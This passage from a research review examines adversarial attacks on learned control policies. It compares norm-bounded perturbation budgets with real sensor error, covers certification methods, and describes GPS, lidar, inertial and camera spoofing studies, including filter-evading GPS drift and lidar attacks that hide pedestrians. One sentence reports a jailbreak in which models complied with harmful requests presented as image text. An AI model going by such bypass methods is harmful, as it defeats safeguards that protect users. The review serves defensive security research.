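Comparing the bound with sensor error requires a limit in physical units, but the standard benchmarks state theirs in standard deviations. The Hopper budget of 0.075, for example, can be converted by multiplying it by the standard deviation of each reading. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* gives these standard deviations for an expert policy, and the Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulated environment, lists the readings and their units. The policies that Zhang and colleagues attacked will have moved somewhat differently, so the results are approximate.

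The torso angle has a standard deviation of 0.0446 radians, or 2.56°. Multiplying this by 0.075 gives a permitted error of 0.19°. The same calculation for the torso's height gives a permitted error of 12 millimetres.

Real inertial units have errors larger than 0.19°. Xsens' *MTi series* lists roll and pitch errors of 0.2° to 0.5° at rest and 0.3° to 0.8° in motion, depending on the model. The error also depends on the software. A Clearpath Robotics datasheet gives a typical error of 0.25° for a unit with one filter, but 0.5° at rest and 2.0° in motion for the same unit with a simpler filter. For gyroscopes, which measure the rate of rotation, Xsens (2019) lists an initial bias of 0.2° per second.

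| Hopper reading | Error that the budget permits | Error of real sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 0.19° | 0.2° to 0.5° at rest, 0.3° to 2.0° in motion |
| Angle of the foot joint | 2.5° | Negligible |
| Forward speed | 0.044 m/s | 0.05 m/s (with satellite positioning) |
| Torso's rate of rotation | 3.5° per second | 0.2° per second (initial bias) |

The budget matches the real sensor error for forward speed but for almost no other measurement. It permits about a tenth of the torso-angle error that a moving robot might have with the simpler filter, and a foot-joint error that no working encoder should make. Hopper's collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence about sensor error, since the adversary could exploit foot-angle readings that a real robot would never produce. Resistance to the attack would also be weak evidence, because the policy might still fail with an ordinary error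 in torso angle. The sensor figures themselves are mostly typical values, not limits. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them exceed a root-mean-square value of the kind given in Clearpath's datasheet.

The conversion also depends on how well the policy controls the robot. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* uses data from a less skilled policy. The torso angle varies more in that data, so the same budget of 0.075 permits an error of 0.23°. The allowed error is therefore larger for a less skilled policy, even though the sensor is no worse.

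None of this is a fault in the theory, which accepts any set B(s). An engineer could give each reading its own limit eᵢ, taken from measurements of the actual sensor and estimator:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ eᵢ for every reading i }

The ANYmal study did roughly this, with a bound of 3° for each orientation angle and zero for the joints. Researchers use a single ε for all readings because it makes algorithms easier to compare.

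### What a certificate guarantees

An attack can only show that a policy fails, while a certificate can show that no perturbation in a given set makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues computed, frame by frame, whether any perturbation in the set could change the policy's chosen action. They found that none could in any frame of the test runs for their most robust Pong policy, but in RoadRunner they could certify only 47.5% of the actions. Once some actions can change, a proof about the final score must cover every alternative, and the number of possible runs grows exponentially. Robots are also difficult because their motor commands vary continuously, and almost any perturbation changes them slightly. For such policies, the method gives an upper bound on how much each command can change, but this does not establish whether the robot stays upright.

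Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the result of the whole run instead. Before the policy receives an observation, their method adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it. A small perturbation then shifts the centre of a wide cloud of possible observations. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original one, so a policy that usually succeeds on the first must often succeed on the second. The adversary may spread its perturbations δ₁, …, δ_T over the T steps as it likes, provided that

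√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector (the ℓ2 norm). If the policy succeeds with probability p when only the added noise disturbs it, then under any such adversary it succeeds with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose p is 99%. With a budget B equal to σ, the guarantee is 91%. With B equal to 2σ, it drops to 63%. More noise would protect against larger perturbations, but it also makes the task harder and lowers p.

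Kumar and colleagues estimated their guarantees from 10,000 runs of each task. In a one-point version of Pong and in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the guaranteed average was higher than the average an undefended policy achieved under attack.

For sensor error, the problem is that all time steps share one budget. A constant error of length b uses b√T of it over T steps. At ANYmal's rate of 50 control steps a second, 20 seconds of walking uses 32 times b, and an hour uses 424 times b. If B equals σ, the certificate covers an hour of constant error only when that error is smaller than 1/424 of the added noise. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in full games of Pong, where the guarantees did not scale with the length of the game. Such a budget suits an attacker who must ration a few perturbations better than it suits a sensor with a fixed offset, which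 errs at every step.

A 2026 method asks for more than a good average. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound the quantity

(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

where R is the return and E the average over runs. For small β this is roughly the average return minus a penalty for its variance, so a policy that usually does well but sometimes fails badly gets a low score. The certificate is a floor under this score. To compute it, they consider every probability distribution over runs that lies within a certain distance of the undisturbed one. The set is larger than it needs to be, which makes the floor cautious, but it turns the search for the worst case into an optimisation problem with only two unknowns.

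Li and her co-authors tested the method on CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a problem of when to replace a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher floors than policies trained for the best average, especially with large budgets, but too much caution in training lowered the floor again. The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, on the grounds that an early error affects everything after it. Kumar and colleagues prove for their own setting that using the whole budget at the first step is the worst case, whereas Li and her co-authors assume it. Their floor is therefore harder to apply to a sensor that starts to fail halfway through a run.

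Both methods also estimate the policy's undisturbed performance from sample runs, normally in a simulator, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the simulator matches the real system. A certificate is useful only if the real errors lie inside the certified set. A proof that Hopper can cope with 0.19° of torso error does not help someone whose sensor errs by 0.5°. Only measurements of the sensor can show whether its errors stay within the set, and four common faults make that doubtful.

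### Bias, delay, dropout and correlated errors

A bias, which is an error that stays roughly constant, may lie inside a box around the raw readings but outside a box around the estimates that the policy receives. A gyroscope bias of 0.2° per second is far below the 3.5° per second that Hopper's budget permits. But an estimator adds up the rate of rotation over time to get an angle, so without correction that bias produces an angle error of 0.19° in about a second and 3° in 15 seconds. The drift that remains after start-up is much smaller, at 18° per hour according to the Xsens leaflet, but it would still reach 3° in ten minutes. Estimators correct roll and pitch by measuring the direction of gravity, though this works less well while the robot is accelerating.

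Delay causes errors larger than the bound more easily. A late reading was correct when the sensor took it, and its error depends on how fast the robot has moved since. In the Hugging Face data, the standard deviation of the torso's rotation rate is about 47° per second. At that rate, the torso turns through the permitted 0.19° in 4 milliseconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds, one control step on ANYmal, gives an error of 0.93°, nearly five times the bound. A larger bound would include this error, but also many that no delay could cause. Training the policy on old observations models delay more accurately.

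A sensor dropout can cause an error far larger than the bound allows. Hopper's average height is 1.35 metres, so a failed sensor that reports zero is wrong by more than 100 times the permitted 12 millimetres. If the software repeats the last good reading instead, the error starts at zero and grows as it would with a delay. Widening the bound to include dropouts would make it useless, because an adversary that can report almost anything leaves the policy with no reliable information. Spoofed signals can exceed the bound by just as much. A dropout, at least, is usually easy to detect, and a policy can learn to act without a reading that is flagged as missing.

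The box also contains too much, because it ignores correlations between errors. It limits each reading separately at each step, so an error can jump from +ε to −ε in consecutive steps. It also allows combinations of readings that no orientation of the robot could produce. ANYmal's policy, for instance, receives the direction of gravity as three numbers that form a vector of length one. A real orientation error changes the three numbers together and preserves that length, but perturbing them separately usually does not. If a policy fails only under such impossible readings, its real sensors will not cause the failure, and training against those readings spends effort on errors that cannot occur.

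Shi and colleagues avoided much of this by perturbing the angles themselves and limiting their rate of change. Their adversary could still hold an error indefinitely, and small errors may be dangerous because they persist. The 2025 review of humanoid security describes a test in which time-correlated inertial errors toppled ANYmal C, which fits that explanation. The robot fell without any hostile commands or pushes, so the result that orientation errors alone are harmless may apply only to one policy and one limit of 3°.

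## The view that small perturbations are the wrong threat to study

The intruder view and the sensor-error view both accept the set B(s) but disagree about what it represents. Other researchers doubt that an attacker would stay inside that set. They based their argument mainly on image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors, so its strength as a criticism of research on robots and vehicles depends on how much of it applies to them.

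### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the argument most fully in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed more than fifty papers that proposed defences for classifiers and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. Many of the papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who cannot succeed subtly can usually make an obvious change instead.

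They sort attackers into five classes by how much freedom the attacker has. Most of their own examples involve media, email and phones, so the last column of the table below adds a case for a robot or vehicle.

| Class | What the attacker may supply | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Example for a robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no human could detect | None found | An intruder on the camera link shifts each pixel by one brightness level |
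| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter | Stickers on a stop sign that people can still read |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems normal to a person | An advertisement whose sound triggers a voice assistant | A pedestrian's shirt printed with a speed-limit sign |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | Stolen goods, in any wrapping that gets them past a security robot |
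| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Any image that unlocks a stolen phone | A cover over a delivery robot's camera |

The norm bound is closest to the first class, but it measures visibility badly. Few people would notice if a picture moved one pixel sideways, but at the edge of a white ball on a black background, that shift changes a pixel by 255 brightness levels. The usual Atari budget permits a change of one level. For a vector of joint angles, human perception doesn't matter, because nobody watches the numbers while the robot walks and only software could notice the change.

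Defence papers often motivated their work with a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument answers the stop sign example, but it doesn't rule out attacks by an intruder in the data path, who may be far from the junction and may want to affect many cars. That intruder may also have easier options, such as taking over the steering, as on Nguyen and colleagues' robot car.

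Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the system to make a mistake. Many defences helped this attacker by making classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. Crude adversarial training also worsened the Hopper policy's performance on ordinary inputs, and far more severely.

One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The inputs that the fast gradient sign method produces are a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet they fool most undefended models. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison of image classifiers, a particular defence was worth the loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1%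 of the time. Few robots are likely to be under attack that often, although a fall or a crash may do far more harm than a mislabelled picture.

### Threat models in reinforcement learning

Papers on reinforcement learning also say little about the attacker. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), observation perturbations are among the most studied attacks, and the usual threat model assumes that the attacker can access or infer the agent's observations. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) justifies a single bounded adversary by listing measurement errors, sensor noise and an intruder who intercepts the data. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its two attackers to such an intruder and to someone spoofing GPS or lidar.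 These threats are very different, and a spoofer doesn't have to keep perturbations within ε.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, object that most attacks in the field require real-time access to the agent, and propose rearranging the scene before the agent starts work instead. They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. Their attacker may put onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot, but can make only a limited number of these changes. The attack greatly reduced the agents' rewards. A person could make these changes by hand, but could hardly make 28,224 tiny shifts in brightness that way. However, Wang and Liu used the policy's gradients to decide which objects to add, so even an attack that makes realistic changes can require an unusually well-informed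 attacker.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined by hand, the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

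They also studied a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries (test submissions) as possible. The first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. After Microsoft tested more than 100 generative AI products, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) similarly reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For instance, a model that refused a harmful written request often complied when the same request appeared as text on an image.

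None of this evidence comes from control systems. The phishing sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so a page that an attacker had used gradients to make look convincingly harmless would not have been in it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers concede in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

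Phishers can also rely on guessing, because they can put up thousands of pages cheaply and keep whatever gets through. Someone trying to crash a particular car may have only one chance, and guessing within the norm bound rarely works against a policy. Random changes never drove Fan and colleagues' robot off its track, for example. An attacker who will not compute a perturbation therefore needs large changes, as the sceptics expect.

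Defenders of the norm bound reply that an attacker does not need the victim's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, which takes more trial and error than using gradients. The attack by Fan and colleagues needed no trial queries to the victim, so query limits, a standard protection for online services, would not have stopped it.

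This answers the claim that attackers lack access to gradients, but not the claim that they prefer easier methods. Fan and colleagues' attacker still needed considerable expertise and control of the policy's input. Published success rates can also be misleading. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers worked less well against real cloud services than earlier papers suggested.

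### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to compare research with practice. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported enough access for attacks that do not need the model. Published black-box attacks most often need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants allowed a number in that range. Most of the others allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice, though every kind of attack they examined was possible at some companies.

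Only 9.2% of the participants' companies made cars or supplied carmakers, so the survey mostly describes other industries. It also measured public access, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger. Robots and cars are examples of this. A company can keep a cloud model on its own servers, but a walking robot usually has its policy on board, where any buyer can study it. The buyer may learn the policy's weaknesses without gaining access to the data path of anyone else's robot. Assuming white-box knowledge is therefore easier to justify for these machines than the survey suggests, but assuming write access is no easier to justify.

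### Whether ordinary security is enough

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached the sceptics' conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after testing widely used Microsoft software with full access to it. They found that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and that those who can are free to make larger ones. Many weaknesses were in the hand-written code that combined the outputs of several models, so a more robust model would not have fixed them.

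Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a calculation. Suppose a standard model has accuracy A, a robust version is less accurate by z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the standard model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile only if

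z < A · p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate. When an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

z < A · p · r / (1 − p + p · r)

For a car, p might be one decision in a million and r might be 1,000. Robustness would then justify a loss in accuracy only if the loss were less than 0.1 percentage points.

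The formula suits a classifier better than a policy. It treats errors as separate events, but a policy's errors can build up, as they did in the attack on Apollo's object tracker. It also assumes that robustness reduces accuracy, but on Humanoid the regularised policy got a higher reward than the standard one even without an attack, so z was negative.

Raff and colleagues then examine eight real or supposedly realistic attacks, none of which involves a control system. The targets include an antivirus program, a spam filter and a tax office's face-recognition system. They conclude that in most cases ordinary measures would have been enough, such as restricting access, checking identity by a second method or having people review the results. For a robot, equivalent measures include authenticating messages between its programs and separately checking each planned movement. But authentication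 does not help against a spoofed signal, because the reading is already false when the sensor sends it.

The antivirus program was an exception. Its customers had a copy on their own computers, so researchers could work out how it made its decisions. Raff and colleagues saw few remedies other than a more robust model. Robots sold to customers are in a similar position. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and expect the need to grow because attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest option as companies close off other routes.

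### Which replies hold

Many researchers defend the norm bound as a minimum test. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues accept the underlying principle that a stronger attacker can always do what a weaker one does. If an attacker can produce every observation in B(s) and others besides, then

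worst return under that attacker ≤ worst return within B(s)

A policy that fails inside the bound must then also fail against this attacker. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker who knows less about a model should not be able to do more damage.

The reply holds only for an intruder who can rewrite the whole observation. Someone spoofing GPS may be able to shift a robot's reported position by a kilometre but cannot alter its joint angles. A policy vulnerable only to false joint angles would fail the bounded test but still be safe from the spoofer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends work on norm bounds, grants that they exclude changes real attackers could make and overstate attackers' power by assuming complete control over the input.

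Passing a test against small perturbations is little evidence that a system will withstand other changes. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that used what was then the best defence against small changes to the images. When they altered background pixels by any amount but left the digits readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing random lines across an image, without any knowledge of the model, typically produced an error within about six tries.

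Another reply is that the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because attackers have had few targets and victims may not recognise or report an attack. This is reasonable for learned controllers. When Apruzzese and colleagues were gathering their evidence in 2022, Momenta's driving system based on reinforcement learning was still three years away. Operators could also mistake a small perturbation for a sensor fault unless they had kept the exact inputs. But the reply gives no positive reason to expect attacks, and one could make the same argument about almost any imagined threat.

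The bound is easier to defend if the research has purposes other than security. Gilmer and colleagues agree that errors found by an optimiser are still errors and worth removing where possible. Raff and colleagues see scientific value in learning why a harmless-looking change can alter a model's behaviour so much.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how large the errors caused by real signal attacks are and how they change over time. The sceptics are right about spoofing if the error in a spoofed position or false lidar reading usually far exceeds any plausible ε. Errors that begin small and grow slowly look more like the sensor faults that engineers already plan for.

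The sceptics' case also depends on whether physical patterns and objects change what a machine does, not only what its detector outputs. The sceptics assume that attackers have easier methods, so their case weakens if most of these methods fail once the vehicle is moving. The intruder view holds only if attackers have a reason to keep their changes small, which depends on what the machine's operators and anomaly detectors would notice.

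Researchers disagree on whether training against bounded perturbations helps with other disturbances. If it does, engineers have a reason to use it even if no attacker stays within the bound. Gilmer and colleagues were doubtful, because the best defences of 2018 had not worked against other kinds of attack on images.

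## How spoofed signals differ from small bounded errors

An attacker who spoofs a sensor changes the policy's observation only indirectly. The false signal passes through the sensor, and then usually through a state estimator or perception software, and each of these changes the error. Whether a norm bound describes the resulting error depends on how large it is when it reaches the policy, how long it lasts and which readings it affects. The answer differs greatly among satellite receivers, lidars, inertial sensors and cameras.

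### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver works out its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Civilian signals carry no proof of their origin, so a receiver can lock on to stronger false ones and report whatever position the spoofer chooses. The error can be a few centimetres or many kilometres, and it lasts as long as the false signal does. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of a kilometre, but a slow drift is much harder to tell from correct readings.

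Suppose the false signal moves the reported position by 0.5 metres per second, and the receiver updates ten times a second. Each update adds 5 centimetres of error, which looks harmless, but after a minute the total is 30 metres. A ball with a radius of 1 metre around the true position contains only the first two seconds of this attack.

The usual safeguard is a Kalman filter with a test for outliers. For a single coordinate, let x be the filter's current estimate, z the new reading, and P and R the variances that the filter assigns to each. The filter accepts the reading only if

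(z − x)² / (P + R) ≤ 3.841

or, equivalently, if z lies within 1.96·√(P + R) of x. It then moves the estimate by a fraction K of the difference. The test is itself a kind of norm bound, but its centre is the filter's estimate and not the true position, so the whole ball moves as the attack succeeds. If K is 0.1, the estimate trails the false signal by a steady 0.5 metres. If √(P + R) is also 0.5 metres, the test allows a difference of 0.98 metres and accepts every reading. After a minute the estimate is more than 29 metres wrong.

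A second, unspoofed sensor can help the filter reject the false signal. Suppose that after each satellite update, a lidar matched against a map removes a tenth of the error in the estimate. The gap between the estimate and the false signal then widens by about 26 centimetres a second. After about three seconds, when the estimate is only about 0.7 metres off, the filter starts to reject the satellite readings.

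Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested how well this protection works in Baidu's Apollo, which combines satellite, lidar and inertial data. They took a four-minute recording from a real car and searched for the false satellite readings that would move the position estimate furthest sideways within ten seconds. In 71% of the ten-second windows, the most effective false readings they found moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres. A car on a local road has to be about 90 centimetres off course to leave the pavement. On artificial data without sensor noise, the largest deviation was 7.6 centimetres.

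In 14% of the real windows, however, the deviation exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. This tended to happen when the filter assigned high uncertainty to its own estimate or to the lidar, and so gave the satellite readings more weight. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the correct lidar positions failed the outlier test and the filter discarded them, which kept the false position in place.

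Shen and colleagues designed an attack that waits for such periods. They tested it by replaying six recordings, not by attacking a moving car. It would have pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of two-minute attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Those figures assume the best settings for each recording, chosen with hindsight. With settings chosen in advance, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker would also have to follow the car and track its true position throughout.

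### Spoofing a learned drone

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) applies a slow GPS drift to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated drone towards a target while avoiding obstacles. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy receives the distance and direction of the target and a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is ahead. It then chooses a speed and a turn. The drone calculates the target's distance and direction from its own estimated position, so false satellite readings alter these two inputs but not the depth image.

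Jung and colleagues first measured how fast they could shift the position estimate of PX4, a widely used autopilot, without triggering its anomaly test. Over 35 seconds of simulated flight, the estimate moved about 39 metres from the true position, and the autopilot accepted the readings throughout. They rounded this rate to 1 metre per second, or 0.1 metres per control step, and applied a steady shift of that size to the policy's position input in a second simulator. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone. The target was 50 metres directly behind the obstacle in one layout, and also 30 metres to the side in the other. In both layouts, the drone reached the target when given its true position but hit the obstacle when given the shifted one.

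The attacker in this test needed the drone's true position, which would take radar or a clear view, but not the policy's parameters or gradients. It shifted the estimate in one fixed direction. The collisions therefore came from a crude, sustained perturbation, whereas an SA-MDP adversary makes an optimal perturbation at every step. But the evidence is thin because Jung and colleagues never ran the autopilot's estimator and the learned policy together, and they show individual flight paths rather than a success rate over many flights.

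The experiment also shows why limiting the position error does not limit how much the observation changes. A sideways error of 10 metres changes the target's apparent direction by about 4° when the target is 150 metres away, but by 45° when it is 10 metres away.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo takes t seconds, the distance is

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real echo moves the point 1.5 metres closer. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains why such pulses work: the receiver cannot distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that arrives while it is waiting for one. False pulses can add points where there is no object. They can also drown out the real echoes, so that an object disappears from the data.

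Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, hid a real object from a moving car's lidar and added a false one. They drove at up to 60 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing beside a private test road. At the top speed, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. It removed at least 97% of the pedestrian's lidar points over most of the approach. In a separate test on an older lidar, the attack added a false wall that averaged about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead and 410 within the last 10 metres.

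Another test used a vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack removed the inflatable car's points from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. The vehicle also stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The test was closed-loop, but it was done at low speed and on a system that relied on lidar to detect objects.

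Some newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which stops attackers from placing points at chosen positions. Others mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own echoes, a technique called fingerprinting. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which studies false points that upset a robot's estimate of its own position, considers random timing an effective defence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that neither protection reliably stops attackers from making pedestrians disappear from the lidar data. Removing real points is harder to prevent than adding false ones because drowning out an echo takes much less precise timing than imitating one.

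Sato and colleagues made objects vanish from fingerprinting lidars. With the car moving at 60 kilometres an hour, the attack on one such lidar succeeded in 50% of frames when the pedestrian was 20 to 30 metres away, but the software missed the pedestrian in about half the frames at that distance even without an attack. Beyond 50 metres, where the software normally detected the pedestrian every time, the attack always succeeded.

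Research on lidar perception often uses a much gentler model. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on lidar, define an adversarial scan as

X′ = { xᵢ + δᵢ }

where each xᵢ is a point on the target object and δᵢ is a shift in three dimensions. The attacker also pays a penalty for large shifts. This model keeps the number of points fixed. When an attack removes a pedestrian, there is no shifted point left to compare with the original. If the software records the lost echo as a distance of zero, the error for a pedestrian 20 metres away is 20 metres. On the other hand, the attack affects only part of the scan. Sato and colleagues mostly worked within an arc of 20°, one eighteenth of a full circle.

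Spoofed points can also shift a robot's estimate of its position on a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. According to *D-SLAMSpoof*, the resulting position errors are abrupt, whereas spoofing satellite signals works best when the position drifts slowly.

### Inertial sensors

Small gyroscopes and accelerometers detect motion through a tiny moving mass. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor outputs false readings of rotation or acceleration. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, tested 25 devices, including phones and self-balancing scooters. Sound affected 23 of them and could push the behaviour of 17 in a chosen direction.

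The attacker has little direct control over the reading. Because the mass vibrates, the false signal normally swings between positive and negative values, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) also describes. It is hard to hold constant because the sensor's sampling rate drifts slightly. Tu and colleagues calculate that a 0.01-hertz change in a 200-hertz sampling rate can alter the frequency of the false reading by 1 hertz, but they also found ways to make the swings uneven so that the errors add up. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) accordingly distinguishes attacks that fill the sensor with arbitrary values from stronger ones that replace its readings completely.

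A norm bound on each step's error allows both oscillating and constant errors, but their effects differ once an estimator turns the rate of rotation into an angle. If an error of 3.5° per second, the limit under Hopper's budget, swings back and forth once a second, the angle error never exceeds about 1.1°. If it stays constant, the angle error reaches 35° in ten seconds, unless another sensor corrects it.

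Tu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was within several metres of the device. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, add that shielding, background noise and the sensor's mounting can weaken the effect. Some drones carry several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so one sound will not disturb them all. Still, of the attacks considered here, this one most resembles the small perturbations of the SA-MDP. A weak disturbance can produce a small error in a few observed values, and the falls of ANYmal C under small, time-correlated inertial errors suggest that such an error can be enough to make a robot fall.

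### Cameras

An attacker can shine a light or laser into a camera, project an image onto the road, or use sound to disturb the lens stabilizer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe how such attacks can cause a system to misread a traffic light or misjudge depth, or blur an image so that the detector misses an object or finds one that does not exist. A drone that estimates its motion from a downward-facing camera may drift if projected light gives it a false fixed point on the ground. Printed patterns also act through the camera, but they change the scene rather than the signal.

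Light can turn a black pixel white, a change far larger than the usual Atari perturbation budget allows. An attacker can flash a projected image in short bursts to get past software that checks for consistency over time. Blur barely alters a clear sky but can greatly change pixels at the edge of a dark vehicle. In both cases, a norm ball wide enough to contain the altered image would also contain images of almost anything else.

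Attackers face practical limits that the norm ball does not capture. They have to aim at a small lens, often on a moving vehicle, and the effect depends on the ambient light. Objects close to the camera, for which a car brakes hardest, are also harder to disguise because they fill more of the image and show more detail.

### From a false reading to a wrong action

A false reading causes harm only if the rest of the vehicle's software doesn't correct it or filter it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph for each attack they reviewed, linking the false signal to the errors it causes and then to a physical outcome. Each link holds only under certain conditions, such as the error appearing in enough consecutive frames. Their main example is a lidar attack that creates a false vehicle ahead.

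In the simplest version of the attack, the false vehicle appears so close that the car brakes at once. But this requires many accurately placed points, and spoofing an object within 5 metres is difficult against modern lidars and detectors. A more practical version places a moving false vehicle further away. The tracking software links its appearances in successive frames into a path and can fill in frames where the attack failed. The prediction software then extends this path until it crosses the car's own. The planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision, even though the attacker placed no points near the car.

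The planner can also react sharply to a small change. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, an earlier review by Xu, Han and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that lands because its false position lies inside a no-fly zone. A few metres are enough if the drone is already near the boundary. The review also describes how a series of slight position shifts can lead a car to the wrong destination, although no single action seems wrong. Steering turns position errors directly into physical movement. A car whose estimated position is 1 metre too far to the right will move 1 metre to the left to correct it.

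Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three other chains of errors on recorded driving data. In one, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In another, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and the combined camera and lidar detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, they made a detector label a car as a motorcycle for half a second, and the tracker deleted that car's history and made no forecast for it. The researchers chose these examples as demonstrations and did not test whether a physical signal could produce the errors.

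They found that combining sensors is the main obstacle to an attack, because a camera may still detect a pedestrian that the lidar misses. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in their review, however, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan's review of 48 studies, found the same gap and also few long or realistic tests. Published success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed against a car with several working sensors.

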